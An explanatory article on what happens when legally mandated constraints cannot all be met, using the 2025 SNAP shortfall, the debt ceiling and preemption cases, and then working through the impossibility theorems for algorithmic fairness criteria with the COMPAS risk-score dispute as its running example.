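# When legally required constraints cannot all be met, and who decides which one gives way

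## What does it mean for legal requirements to be impossible to meet together?

Governments often attach several requirements to a single decision. A benefits agency has to stay within its budget and pay everyone who qualifies. A court that uses risk scores may have to keep them accurate and keep their mistakes from falling mainly on one race. Usually some decision meets all the requirements. When none does, whoever decides will break at least one, even if no one has settled which it should be. Lawyers and philosophers have long known about this problem, but it has drawn new attention since 2016, when computer scientists proved that popular definitions of fairness for predictive software conflict with one another.

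A constraint is a condition that a decision or system must meet. A mandated constraint is one imposed by a law or a binding political instruction, and a hard constraint is one that nobody may break under any circumstances. The feasible set is the set of available decisions that meet every constraint. Constraints are jointly unsatisfiable when this set is empty, even if each constraint could be met on its own. Whether the set is empty often depends on which decisions count as available, as several of the cases below show.

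### A welfare office with three rules

Suppose a welfare office has 12 eligible applicants, spends xᵢ on applicant i, and works under three hard constraints. It may spend at most 100 in total (x₁ + … + x₁₂ ≤ 100), it must serve all 12 applicants (every xᵢ > 0), and it must spend at least 10 on each person it serves (xᵢ ≥ 10 whenever xᵢ > 0). Serving everyone costs at least 12 × 10 = 120, which is 20 over budget, so the feasible set, meaning the set of spending plans that meet all three constraints, is empty.

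Yet the office can obey any two of the rules:

- Budget and coverage: pay all 12 people about 8.33 each, and miss the minimum.
- Budget and minimum: pay ten people 10 each, and turn two away.
- Coverage and minimum: pay all 12 people 10 each, and overspend by 20.

So it makes no sense to look for one faulty rule. Chinneck, in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, calls a group like this an irreducible infeasible system, meaning that its constraints cannot all be met together, but removing any one makes it possible to meet the rest. *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2007) calls the equivalent a minimal unsatisfiable subset. Software can search for such groups, which is useful in a rulebook with thousands of conditions, but the search does not determine which rule the office should give up. Another standard approach Chinneck lists, keeping as many constraints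 as possible, does not settle the choice here either, because three different pairs tie.

In November 2025, the United States faced legal requirements for food aid that it could not all meet. SNAP, the federal food-aid programme formerly called food stamps, lost its regular funding during a government shutdown. The federal judge Talwani (2025) explained in *Memorandum and Order* that aid "shall be furnished to all eligible households" and that total benefits may not exceed what Congress has appropriated. A normal month of benefits costs roughly $8.2 billion. The emergency reserve held $4.65 billion, according to government figures in Fortune (2025). On those figures, the government could not stay within the spending limit, cover every eligible household and pay the usual amounts all at once.

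Congress had ranked these rules in advance, though. Under *7 USC 2027*, when needs exceed the appropriation, the Secretary of Agriculture "shall direct State agencies to reduce the value of such allotments", regardless of any other provision in the same chapter. Everyone stays on the rolls but receives less, as in the welfare office's option of paying 8.33 each.

### Where the conflict comes from

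Rules can clash because of their wording, because of mathematics, or because of the facts on the day.

A conflict in wording is the easiest to spot. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963), Justice Brennan gave a well-known hypothetical example in which a federal order bans marketing any avocado with more than 7 per cent oil and California bans any with less than 8 per cent, so no avocado can satisfy both. In the actual case, California did require at least 8 per cent oil, but the federal standard for Florida fruit was based on picking date, size and weight. The growers could apparently satisfy both by leaving the fruit on the tree a little longer, and the Court found no impossibility. Other claims that two laws cannot both be obeyed deserve the same check before anyone chooses which law to break.

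Mathematical conflicts are harder to see, because each rule looks sensible beside the others. An instruction to give each of three regions at least 40 per cent of a ministry's budget cannot be met with a budget of any size, because the shares add up to at least 120 per cent. The fairness criteria conflict in a related way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, two common ones cannot both hold when groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, except in unusual cases such as perfect prediction. This conflict is less purely mathematical than the one over regional budgets, because it depends on a real difference between the groups. Still, an agency that buys a scoring tool can rarely do much about how often people in each group repay loans or return to crime.

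The welfare office's rules conflict only because of the facts. If two of the applicants find work, ten remain eligible, and the same three rules can all be met, at exactly 100. The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed in 1980 to call a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The office's rules pass that test. A defence lawyer's duties to keep a client's confidences and to be candid with the court, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, also pass, because they never conflict in a world where clients do not commit perjury, but they still conflict for a lawyer whose client has just lied under oath.

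The American debt ceiling is a famous example of such a conflict in public law. Separate laws fix how much the federal government spends, how much it taxes and how much it may owe. In the summer of 2011, the debt was close to the legal cap of $14.294 trillion, and the spending that Congress had ordered exceeded the taxes it had authorized. Buchanan and Dorf (2012), in *How to Choose the Least Unconstitutional Option*, call the President's position a "trilemma" in which he could borrow past the cap, raise taxes on his own authority or withhold spending, and each would usurp a power of Congress. The conflict depended on how much the government already owed and how much money was coming in, and the wording of the three laws alone did not make it inevitable.

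Because such a conflict depends on facts, someone can sometimes resolve it by changing the facts and leaving every rule intact. The SNAP conflict ended this way when Congress voted new money, so that the rule against exceeding the appropriation was no longer an obstacle. The debt ceiling case is slightly different, because Congress raised the cap in August 2011 and so relaxed one of the conflicting rules. Changing the facts works only if someone has the power to change them and there is still time. *Normative Inconsistency* (Payette, 2017) describes the work of the logician Hamblin, who used the word "quandary" for a situation in which every action open to a person is illegal. Under some codes a person can avoid quandaries, but only by taking the right steps beforehand. For example, if the office may add last year's savings to its budget, it can avoid the problem by having put aside 20 in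 time. If it discovers the shortfall in the last week of the year, it may be too late to avoid the conflict.

### What anyone can do about it

When the feasible set is empty, the possible responses are these:

- Drop a rule.
- Relax a rule, or several. The office could pay everyone 9 and spend 108, which misses both the minimum and the budget by a little.
- Rank the rules, so that the lower one yields whenever two collide.
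- Change the facts.
- Stop deciding by this method at all.

Dropping a rule can still leave a choice to make. If the office gives up full coverage, it must pick the two people who get nothing, and ranking the three rules won't help, because the coverage rule supports all 12 applicants equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general problem with *Sophie's Choice*, a novel in which a concentration-camp guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. The same rule supports saving either child. The entry also gives a simpler objection to fixed rankings, that few rules should always take priority. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but not when the harm is mild and the promise is important. A legislature that ranks its rules in advance gains predictability but accepts that the ranking will be wrong in some cases.

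When no ranking of the constraints exists, someone has to make one at the time. Buchanan and Dorf argue that the President should have ignored the debt ceiling. They rank an unauthorized tax increase second, more tentatively, and unilateral spending cuts last. Their guidelines are to take as little unconstitutional power as possible, to do as little other harm as possible, and to leave others able to undo the damage. Much of the disagreement over which law to break is about which laws are hard constraints. A critic on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, argues that the executive has always had reasonable discretion to prioritize when money is short, and that more than two centuries of practice contradict the idea that spending less than Congress appropriated violates the Constitution. If that is right, the spending laws were never hard constraints, and it was always possible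 to meet every constraint that was.

Judges also disagree about whether giving up the activity counts as a way to comply. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013), a U.S. Supreme Court case, New Hampshire law in effect required a stronger warning on a generic drug, while federal law forbade the manufacturer to change the label. The company could have obeyed both laws by not selling the drug. The majority rejected this as a solution because in every earlier case where the Court had found impossibility, the company could have avoided the conflict by ceasing to act. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought it was literally possible for the company to comply with both laws, either by leaving the state or by staying and paying damages.

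A public agency usually cannot leave the market, but it can scrap a scoring tool and hand the files to caseworkers. This is useful because some constraints apply only to the tool and disappear with it. Others remain, such as a budget of 100 for 12 applicants, which limits caseworkers just as it limited the software.

Whatever the response, someone or something has to choose it. It could be the optimizer, a program that searches for the best decision under the constraints it receives and may return a compromise that no official ever discussed. It could be the engineer who set up the optimizer, perhaps without thinking of the settings as a legal matter. It could also be the agency that runs the programme, the court that hears the complaint, or the legislature that wrote the rules and can rewrite them.

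In the SNAP case, the agency, the courts and Congress all acted within weeks. On 24 October the Department of Agriculture suspended all November benefits, saying it could not lawfully use the reserve. A week later Talwani concluded that it had to use the reserve, and that the law provided for reduced payments, not suspension, while money remained. She added that the department could transfer other funds and pay in full, so it was no longer clear that the rules conflicted. Love, Norton and colleagues describe what followed. The department announced payments at 50 per cent of the normal level, then found an error and raised them to 65 per cent. A court in Rhode Island ordered full payment, but Justice Jackson of the Supreme Court paused that order. Congress then funded the programme through September 2026, which left open whether the department had acted lawfully in November. The ranking that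 Congress had written into the statute governed how to share out a shortfall, but most of the dispute was about whether there had to be a shortfall and how big it should be.

### Predictions and their errors

Many of the disputed decisions rest on predictions about people, such as who will repay a loan, do well in a job, or commit another crime. To state a fairness rule for such predictions, we have to count the correct and the wrong ones separately. In an invented example, a court uses a prediction tool on 100 defendants, and police later rearrest 40 of them.

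| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool predicted rearrest | 30 (correct) | 12 (false positives) | 42 |
| Tool predicted no rearrest | 10 (false negatives) | 48 (correct) | 58 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 40 of 100, or 40 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome for whom the tool predicted it, here 12 of 60, or 20 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool missed, here 10 of 40, or 25 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of people for whom the tool predicted the outcome who have it, here 30 of 42, or about 71 per cent.

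The false positive rate is easy to get wrong by dividing by the wrong total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness mistakenly defines it as a share of everyone predicted to have the trait, which would give 12 of 42 here, or about 29 per cent. The false positive rate matters to a defendant who will stay out of trouble, because it measures the risk that the tool will flag such a person anyway. A judge assessing a flagged defendant has more use for the positive predictive value. A fairness rule typically requires one or more of these rates to be equal across groups, so it constrains the numbers in the table.

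American discrimination law mostly uses other concepts. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a neutral practice that lacks adequate justification. The law does have a numerical benchmark, the four-fifths rule, which Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* traces to 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. An employer needs only the selection rates to calculate this, not whether any predictions were correct.

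## Why can common fairness criteria not all hold at once?

In 2016, two sides disputed whether COMPAS, a risk tool made by the company Northpointe, was racially biased. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend, and Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Both sides looked at the same defendants, but they compared different error rates and reached opposite conclusions.

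*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published that May, describes how reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores from the sheriff and matched them with court and jail records. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as a prediction of it.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
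| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged black people almost twice as often as white people. It had also given low scores far more often to white defendants who were arrested again than to black defendants who were. The reporters concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

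Northpointe replied that a flag meant about the same thing for both races, since roughly 60 per cent of flagged people in each group were arrested again. The company said the error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". ProPublica answered that defendants see it differently, especially those wrongly marked as future criminals. It added that 51 per cent of black defendants reoffended but COMPAS flagged 59 per cent, while 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended but COMPAS flagged 35 per cent.

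That answer wrongly describes the 45 per cent as the share of black defendants rated higher-risk whom the tool misclassified. That share is 805 of 2,174, or 37 per cent. The matching figure for white defendants is 41 per cent, so on this measure the error rate is slightly higher for white defendants.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters also made an error in building their data set that inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates but does affect the predictive values, so the 63 and 59 per cent in the table are less reliable than the error rates above them.

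Neither correction settles the argument, because both sides had described the tool more or less accurately and disagreed about which rates should be equal. That leaves the question of whether Northpointe could have built a tool that satisfied everyone.

### The equation behind the COMPAS dispute

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why common fairness criteria cannot all hold at once, using an equation that takes a few lines to derive. The equation applies to a group of N people with base rate p, false positive rate FPR, false negative rate FNR and positive predictive value PPV.

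1. The number of people with the outcome is pN. The tool catches all of them except the share FNR, so there are pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, and wrong flags are the remaining 1 − PPV. So there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, or pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV in total.
3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people without the outcome, which is (1 − p)N.

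The N cancels, leaving

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome in the group. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only these odds differ on the right side of the equation, so the false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent.

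| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 350 | 140 |
| Missed | 150 | 60 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged wrongly | 150 | 60 |
| Left alone correctly | 350 | 740 |
| Positive predictive value | 350/500 = 70% | 140/200 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

The odds of having the outcome are 1 in group A and 1/4 in group B, and the false positive rate is four times as high in A. In each group, the tool flags as many people as have the outcome, and the same share of its flags are correct, so it isn't treating anyone in group A more harshly in any obvious sense. But group A has more people with the outcome, so it gets more wrong flags, and those flags are divided by a smaller number of people without the outcome.

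Adjusting the false negative rate doesn't help much. If the PPV stays at 0.7, the false positive rate in group B cannot exceed 10.7 per cent, even if the tool identifies everyone who has the outcome. To bring group A's false positive rate down to B's 7.5 per cent, the tool would have to miss more than four-fifths of the people in A who have the outcome.

The one exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Its PPV is 1, so the right-hand side is zero whatever the base rate, and the false negative rates can be equal too. A tool could do this by flagging only cases where an error is impossible, if there are any, but criminal justice has few such cases.

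When the base rates differ and some flags are wrong, PPV, the false positive rate and the false negative rate cannot all be equal between the groups. Chouldechova works through the choices for Broward County. To keep PPV and the false positive rate for black defendants at the white levels, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 per cent of black reoffenders, instead of 28 per cent. If PPV and the false negative rate are equal, the false positive rates differ, as in the example above. The third choice is to equalize both error rates and let PPV vary. If COMPAS had had the same error rates for black defendants as for white ones, its PPV would have been about 70 per cent for black defendants and 59 per cent for white ones. Chouldechova thinks equalizing the error rates may be the best choice in at least some cases.

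Unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a court gives flagged defendants the longest sentence in the permitted range and everyone else the shortest. Then among people who would not have reoffended, the racial gap in average sentence equals the length of the range times the gap in false positive rates. With a 12-month range and the Broward figures, black defendants in this group would receive sentences about two and a half months longer on average.

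The equation shows that some racial gap in Broward was unavoidable, but not that the gap was as small as it could be. It also does not make the data trustworthy. The outcome that matters is reoffending, but the records contain arrests. According to the FBI figures Chouldechova cites, American police clear 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If they catch offenders of one race more often than the other, both the base rates in the table and the error rates are wrong.

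### The same conflict for risk scores

Courts often see a score and not a yes-or-no flag, and a score allows more ways to be fair. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered tools that give each person a probability of having the outcome. They asked for three things:

- **Calibration within groups.** In each group, p per cent of the people with a score of p per cent have the outcome.
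- **Balance for the positive class.** People who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions are equal error rates adapted to scores. Calibration is close to equal PPV but not identical, because even if each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, flagged people in one group may have higher scores than flagged people in the other, which gives that group a higher PPV. Calibration also depends on which groups one compares. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 47.5 per cent of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men.

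Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

Calibration means that if ten people in a group have a score of 30 per cent, three of them have the outcome. Their ten scores also add up to 3. The same holds at every other score, so the group's scores add up to the number of people in it with the outcome. The group's average score therefore equals its base rate, p.

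Now let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. The group's average is a mixture of the two, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, that means x = 1 − y and also x = (1 − y)/4. Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction, where everyone with the outcome scores 100 per cent and everyone without it scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conditions do not conflict.

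Neither exception, perfect prediction or equal base rates, is much use to a court. Northpointe's own analysis put COMPAS at about 0.7 on the usual measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If base rates are equal, a tool can always meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but a judge could not use that score to distinguish one defendant from another. A more informative score that meets the conditions may exist, but if people with identical records must get identical scores, finding out whether it does is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

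One might hope that a small tolerance would rescue the three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem, in which each required equality holds to within a fraction ε. Then either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other, or people with the outcome score at least 1 − f(ε) on average in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

With a tolerance of 1 per cent, f(ε) is about 0.105. The Broward base rates are 12 points apart and COMPAS is far below an average score of 89.5 per cent for reoffenders, so no tool of its quality could have met all three conditions to within 1 per cent. But with a tolerance of 5 per cent, f(ε) is about 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules anything out for groups 12 points apart. Some attempts to get round the conflict start from this limit of the theorem.

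By the 1970s, researchers comparing definitions of a fair employment or school test had found the same kind of incompatibility. The 2016 proofs are more general because they assume almost nothing about how the scores are produced.

### Equal selection rates conflict with both

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, and equal selection rates conflict with each side's preferred criterion.

The conflict with calibration follows from the first step of the proof. A calibrated tool's average score in each group equals that group's base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different average scores.

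For equal error rates, note that the tool selects some people with the outcome and some without it. If it selects a share t of the former and a share f of the latter, and these shares are the same in both groups, then the difference between the groups' selection rates is

(difference in base rates) × (t − f).

Suppose the outcome occurs in 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. In both groups, the tool selects 70 per cent of people with the outcome (t) and 30 per cent of people without it (f). It then selects 50 per cent of group A and 38 per cent of group B. The 12-point gap equals the difference in base rates (30 points) multiplied by t − f (0.4). The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or t = f, and a tool with t = f is as likely to select someone without the outcome as someone with it.

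*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026), a paper from the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, gives an example of the second possibility. In its invented case, a bank screens 8,000 mortgage applications, and 33 per cent of experienced workers but only 10 per cent of young ones would repay on time. The bank's tool selects 30 per cent of each age group, and its error rates are also equal across the groups. But it selects 30 per cent of the people who would repay and 30 per cent of those who would not, so it does no better than choosing applicants at random. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on equal selection rates as a test of fairness.

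A weaker demand than equal selection rates is that the tool be equally harsh, meaning that the number of people it flags bears the same ratio to the number who have the outcome in each group. This was ProPublica's point about flagging 59 per cent when 51 per cent reoffended. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, proved that it joins the conflict as well. The harshness ratio equals

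t + f × (1 − p)/p,

so if t and f are the same in both groups and f is above zero, a difference in base rates makes the harshness differ. Miconi sorts the common measures into three families: error rates, predictive values, and harshness. If the base rates differ and the tool is neither perfect nor trivial, equalizing one whole family guarantees that something in each of the others will be unequal.

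However, one measure from each family can be equal across groups at the same time. In the example with two groups of 1,000, harshness, PPV and the false negative rate are all equal. The unequal measures are the false positive rate and how often people the tool does not flag turn out to have the outcome. Someone who looked only at the equal measures could truthfully report that the tool passed three fairness tests.

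### Human judges face the same conflict

These proofs use only counts of people with and without the outcome and of people with high and low predictions, so they apply whether the predictions come from software, a judge or a coin toss. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, concludes that the problem lies in predicting risk at all, not in using an algorithm to do it.

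For this reason, scrapping the tool and handing the files to caseworkers, an option described earlier, does not always resolve the conflict. If the law requires equal error rates and equal predictive values in the decisions themselves, caseworkers cannot meet both requirements either, unless they predict perfectly, avoid every false positive or serve groups with equal base rates.

A tool does make the failure easier to see. Judges rarely write down a probability, so no one can check their calibration, and one judge may not handle enough cases for anyone to compare error rates by race. The COMPAS dispute was possible because Northpointe's tool put a score in every defendant's file. A judge without the tool could have had the same disparities, or worse ones, but reporters would have found them harder to document.

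The same conflict arises in medicine. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women. At least one of three things will happen: the test's probabilities will be systematically off for at least one sex, non-carriers of one sex will get higher scores on average than non-carriers of the other, or carriers of one sex will get higher scores on average than carriers of the other. Doctors have no reason to want any of these outcomes, but they cannot avoid all three by being careful.

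### Results from 2026

Recent papers have extended the theorems in several directions, and not all of the extensions matter equally for law.

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) extends the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values to decisions with more than two outcomes or groups. It also finds that equal selection rates and equal error rates, which conflict for any useful yes-or-no prediction, can both hold under very specific conditions when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose two groups have the same share of people who commit no crime and differ only in how many commit minor and serious crimes. A tool that cannot distinguish minor from serious offenders can then satisfy both criteria and still help predict who will offend at all.

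A popular remedy is to remove information about race or sex from the data before anyone builds a tool on it. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows that the fairness criteria still conflict after this is done. If the cleaned data look the same for both groups overall, any tool built on them will have equal selection rates, but will violate calibration and, for yes-or-no outcomes, equal error rates. If the data look the same for both groups only among people with the same outcome, the tool will have equal error rates, but will violate equal selection rates and calibration. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that data cleaned in both ways at once carry no information about the outcome when base rates differ.

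The Smolas treat a fairness criterion as a requirement that some quantity computed from a person's data have the same average in both groups. For equal selection rates, the quantity is 1 if the tool selects the person and 0 if it does not. In the theorem that gives their paper its name, they prove that if the two groups' data differ in any way, a tool that satisfies any finite number of these criteria still violates another. One can picture the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion requires the arrow to have no length in one direction, so a finite number of criteria always leaves some directions unchecked. Unlike the older theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

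The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the criterion that fails may be one that nobody cares about. The theorem counts any difference between the groups' data, such as a slightly higher average age. Smola and Smola note that if only a limited family of criteria matters, a finite list can cover it. Their framework also assumes two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and leaves out definitions of fairness based on individuals or on causes. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to certify a tool as fair in general just because it passed a regulator's checklist, but it doesn't prevent a legislature from requiring three particular criteria and nothing more. That legislature still faces the older problem that the three may conflict with each other.

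The same paper has a more practical result, a lower limit on the unfairness of a useful tool. For yes-or-no decisions, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least the gap in base rates times (t − f), where t and f are again the shares of people with and without the outcome whom the tool selects. On ProPublica's figures, the limit for Broward County is about 3.5 percentage points, and the actual sum was about 45. The version of COMPAS imagined above, with the white error rates for both races, would have been at the limit, flagging about 38 per cent of black defendants and 35 per cent of white ones. Its predictive values would have been unequal, but the limit does not count that gap. Different base rates therefore forced Northpointe to be unfair by some measure, but the error rates differed so much because it put predictive value first.

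Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, shows that even a single fairness criterion can require worse decisions for some people. The criterion is the average loss from errors outside a group divided by the average loss inside it, with 1 meaning equality. Than's first theorem assumes that the outcome is partly unpredictable for the group, so even the best possible rule makes some errors there. Suppose that rule is wrong about 20 per cent of the group, while a good rule could be wrong about only 5 per cent of everyone else. Equality then requires an error rate of at least 20 per cent for everybody, which means making worse decisions about the people who are easier to predict. Than proves a companion result for cases where the outcome is predictable but the type of model in use is too crude to predict it for one group. A richer type of model could then help, but more data for the same type would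 not.

Than also argues that learning from a limited sample creates disparity even when a perfect and perfectly fair rule exists, but the support for this claim is weaker. The theorem shows that for any learning method there is some problem on which the expected ratio, with a minimum value set for the denominator, is at least 1/4. A ratio of 1 means equality, so a tool could satisfy this bound while treating both groups the same. The conflict between equality and accuracy in the first theorem and its companion matters for law because a statute may require both. But it differs from the COMPAS problem. A legislature could avoid this conflict by accepting less accuracy, whereas accepting less accuracy does not by itself reconcile calibration with equal error rates.

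Nearly all of this work takes base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead considers that people may change their behavior depending on how a tool will treat them. For example, they may work harder to repay a loan if repayment reliably improves their score. The tool then partly determines the base rates, so its designer has some influence over the difference in base rates that makes the criteria conflict.

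## Can the fairness conflict be avoided?

The theorems rule out exact equality on several fairness measures at once when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Some researchers have tried to avoid the conflict by loosening the criteria or applying them to different parts of a decision. Others deny that fairness requires all of the criteria.

### Accept small gaps

Bell, Bynum and colleagues point out in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that people who run these tools rarely need rates to be exactly equal. They may accept false positive rates that differ between two groups by up to 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points.

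Their simplest result is about false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy (the share of all predictions that are correct). Picture a square in which every point is one combination of the two error rates for the first group. If the tolerance is γ and the base rates differ by d, the share of the square for which the second group can have matching rates is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d².

With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, this share is 75 per cent. It reaches 100 per cent when the tolerance is half the difference in base rates. But many points in the square describe tools that nobody knows how to build, so a large share does not mean a fair tool is easy to make.

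Positive predictive value (PPV) is harder to handle, and Bell and colleagues found no such formula for it. ProPublica's figures can illustrate a five-point tolerance in Broward County. Suppose COMPAS kept its error rates for white defendants, but its false positive rate for black defendants fell from 45 to 28 per cent and its false negative rate rose from 28 to 53 per cent. Chouldechova's equation then gives a PPV of about 64 per cent for black defendants, against 59 per cent for white ones, so all three gaps are within five points. The court would wrongly flag roughly 300 fewer black defendants, but miss roughly 470 more who were later arrested again.

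Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in five real data sets, covering Ukrainian exams, Portuguese school grades, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and an American census survey. Instead of a fixed margin, which is too generous when rates are low, they required each group's rates to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. For example, false positive rates of 0.2 and 4 per cent are less than five points apart, but one is twenty times the other. In 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and grouping, they could select a set of people that met all three criteria without lowering PPV.

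This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the program used people's actual outcomes to select them. It shows that a fair selection exists, but not how to find one in advance. Some of the successes were also rather easy to achieve. In the diabetes data, the base rates were 90 per cent for women and 45 per cent for men, and a solution existed only if the program selected 5 to 10 per cent of patients. A selection that small misses around nine in ten of the people with the outcome, so the false negative rates of men and women cannot differ by much.

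### Calibrate the scores and equalize the decisions

A court might want scores that mean the same thing for every group and decisions that have the same error rates for every group. Reich and Vijaykumar show in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that a court can sometimes have both if it applies one known cutoff to everyone's score.

Suppose a court uses a tool that scores each person's risk of some outcome, and detains anyone who scores at least 50 per cent. Two groups have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50 and 40 per cent. In both groups, the tool flags 70 per cent of people with the outcome and 30 per cent of people without it. Within each group, it gives everyone it flags the same score and everyone else a lower one.

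| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who have the outcome | 350 of 500 | 280 of 460 |
| Score for flagged people | 70% | 61% |
| Other people who have the outcome | 150 of 500 | 120 of 540 |
| Score for other people | 30% | 22% |

These scores are calibrated, and the cutoff lies between them in both groups. The court therefore detains exactly the people the tool flagged, and its error rates are the same for both groups.

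The theorems still hold. PPV differs between the groups, and people without the outcome have an average score of 42 per cent in group A and 34 per cent in group B. The equal error rates also depend entirely on the cutoff. A judge who detained only people scoring 65 per cent or more would detain half of group A and nobody in group B.

The method also needs a fairly accurate tool. If group B's base rate were 20 per cent, only 37 per cent of the people flagged there would have the outcome. Their calibrated score would fall below the cutoff, so the court would release them. In every group, the share of people who have the outcome must be at least as high as the cutoff among those flagged and below it among those not flagged. Better data makes this easier, so removing informative data to make a tool fairer can backfire.

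Reich and Vijaykumar's full method produces more detailed scores than the two in the example, but it must assign some of them partly at random. With a cutoff of 54 per cent, it removed the racial gaps in COMPAS's error rates and kept the scores calibrated. In a second test, they used an American household survey to simulate a lender, and counted people as creditworthy if they could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. They required only that creditworthy people have the same chance of a loan whatever their education.

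| | Creditworthy, more educated: approved | Creditworthy, less educated: approved | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, no fairness rule | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| All data, equal approval and calibration | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive data removed | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

The fairness rule helped less educated applicants but hurt more educated ones and, slightly, the lender. Removing sensitive data was worse for all three.

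Raghavan objects that the method works only if the human decision maker applies a simple cutoff to the score, which may not be acceptable in practice. A judge who weighs the score against other evidence will not reproduce the planned error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar offer a version that works for a range of cutoffs, but fewer tools can meet its requirements and the scores are less accurate.

### Withhold some predictions

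Some researchers let a tool refer cases to a person instead of predicting every one. If the referred cases are chosen well, the remaining cases may have the same base rate in each group, and the criteria then no longer conflict for those cases. Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B have the outcome. The tool could refer group A's riskiest cases until only a fifth of the people left in that group have it.

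Raghavan replies that the theorems still apply to the whole process, including the person who takes the difficult cases. In this example, that person receives a set of high-risk people from group A and faces the original problem, which an auditor who checked only the tool would miss.

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) studied a cruder way of withholding predictions. Their method keeps the scores calibrated and equalizes one kind of error between groups, such as the average score of people without the outcome, but not the other. It chooses some members of the better-predicted group at random and gives them the group's base rate as their score. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of a group has the same base rate as the group.

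Suppose people without the outcome score 30 per cent on average in group A and 20 per cent in group B, where the base rate is 40 per cent. To raise group B's average to 30 per cent, the tool must give the base rate to a share α of its members, where

α = (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 1/2.

So half of group B, chosen at random, lose their individual predictions. Someone in group B with a risk of 5 per cent may now receive a score of 40 per cent, and nobody in group A is better off. If group A's base rate is 50 per cent, the change also creates a second gap between the groups. People with the outcome used to score 70 per cent on average in both groups, but those in group B now average 55 per cent.

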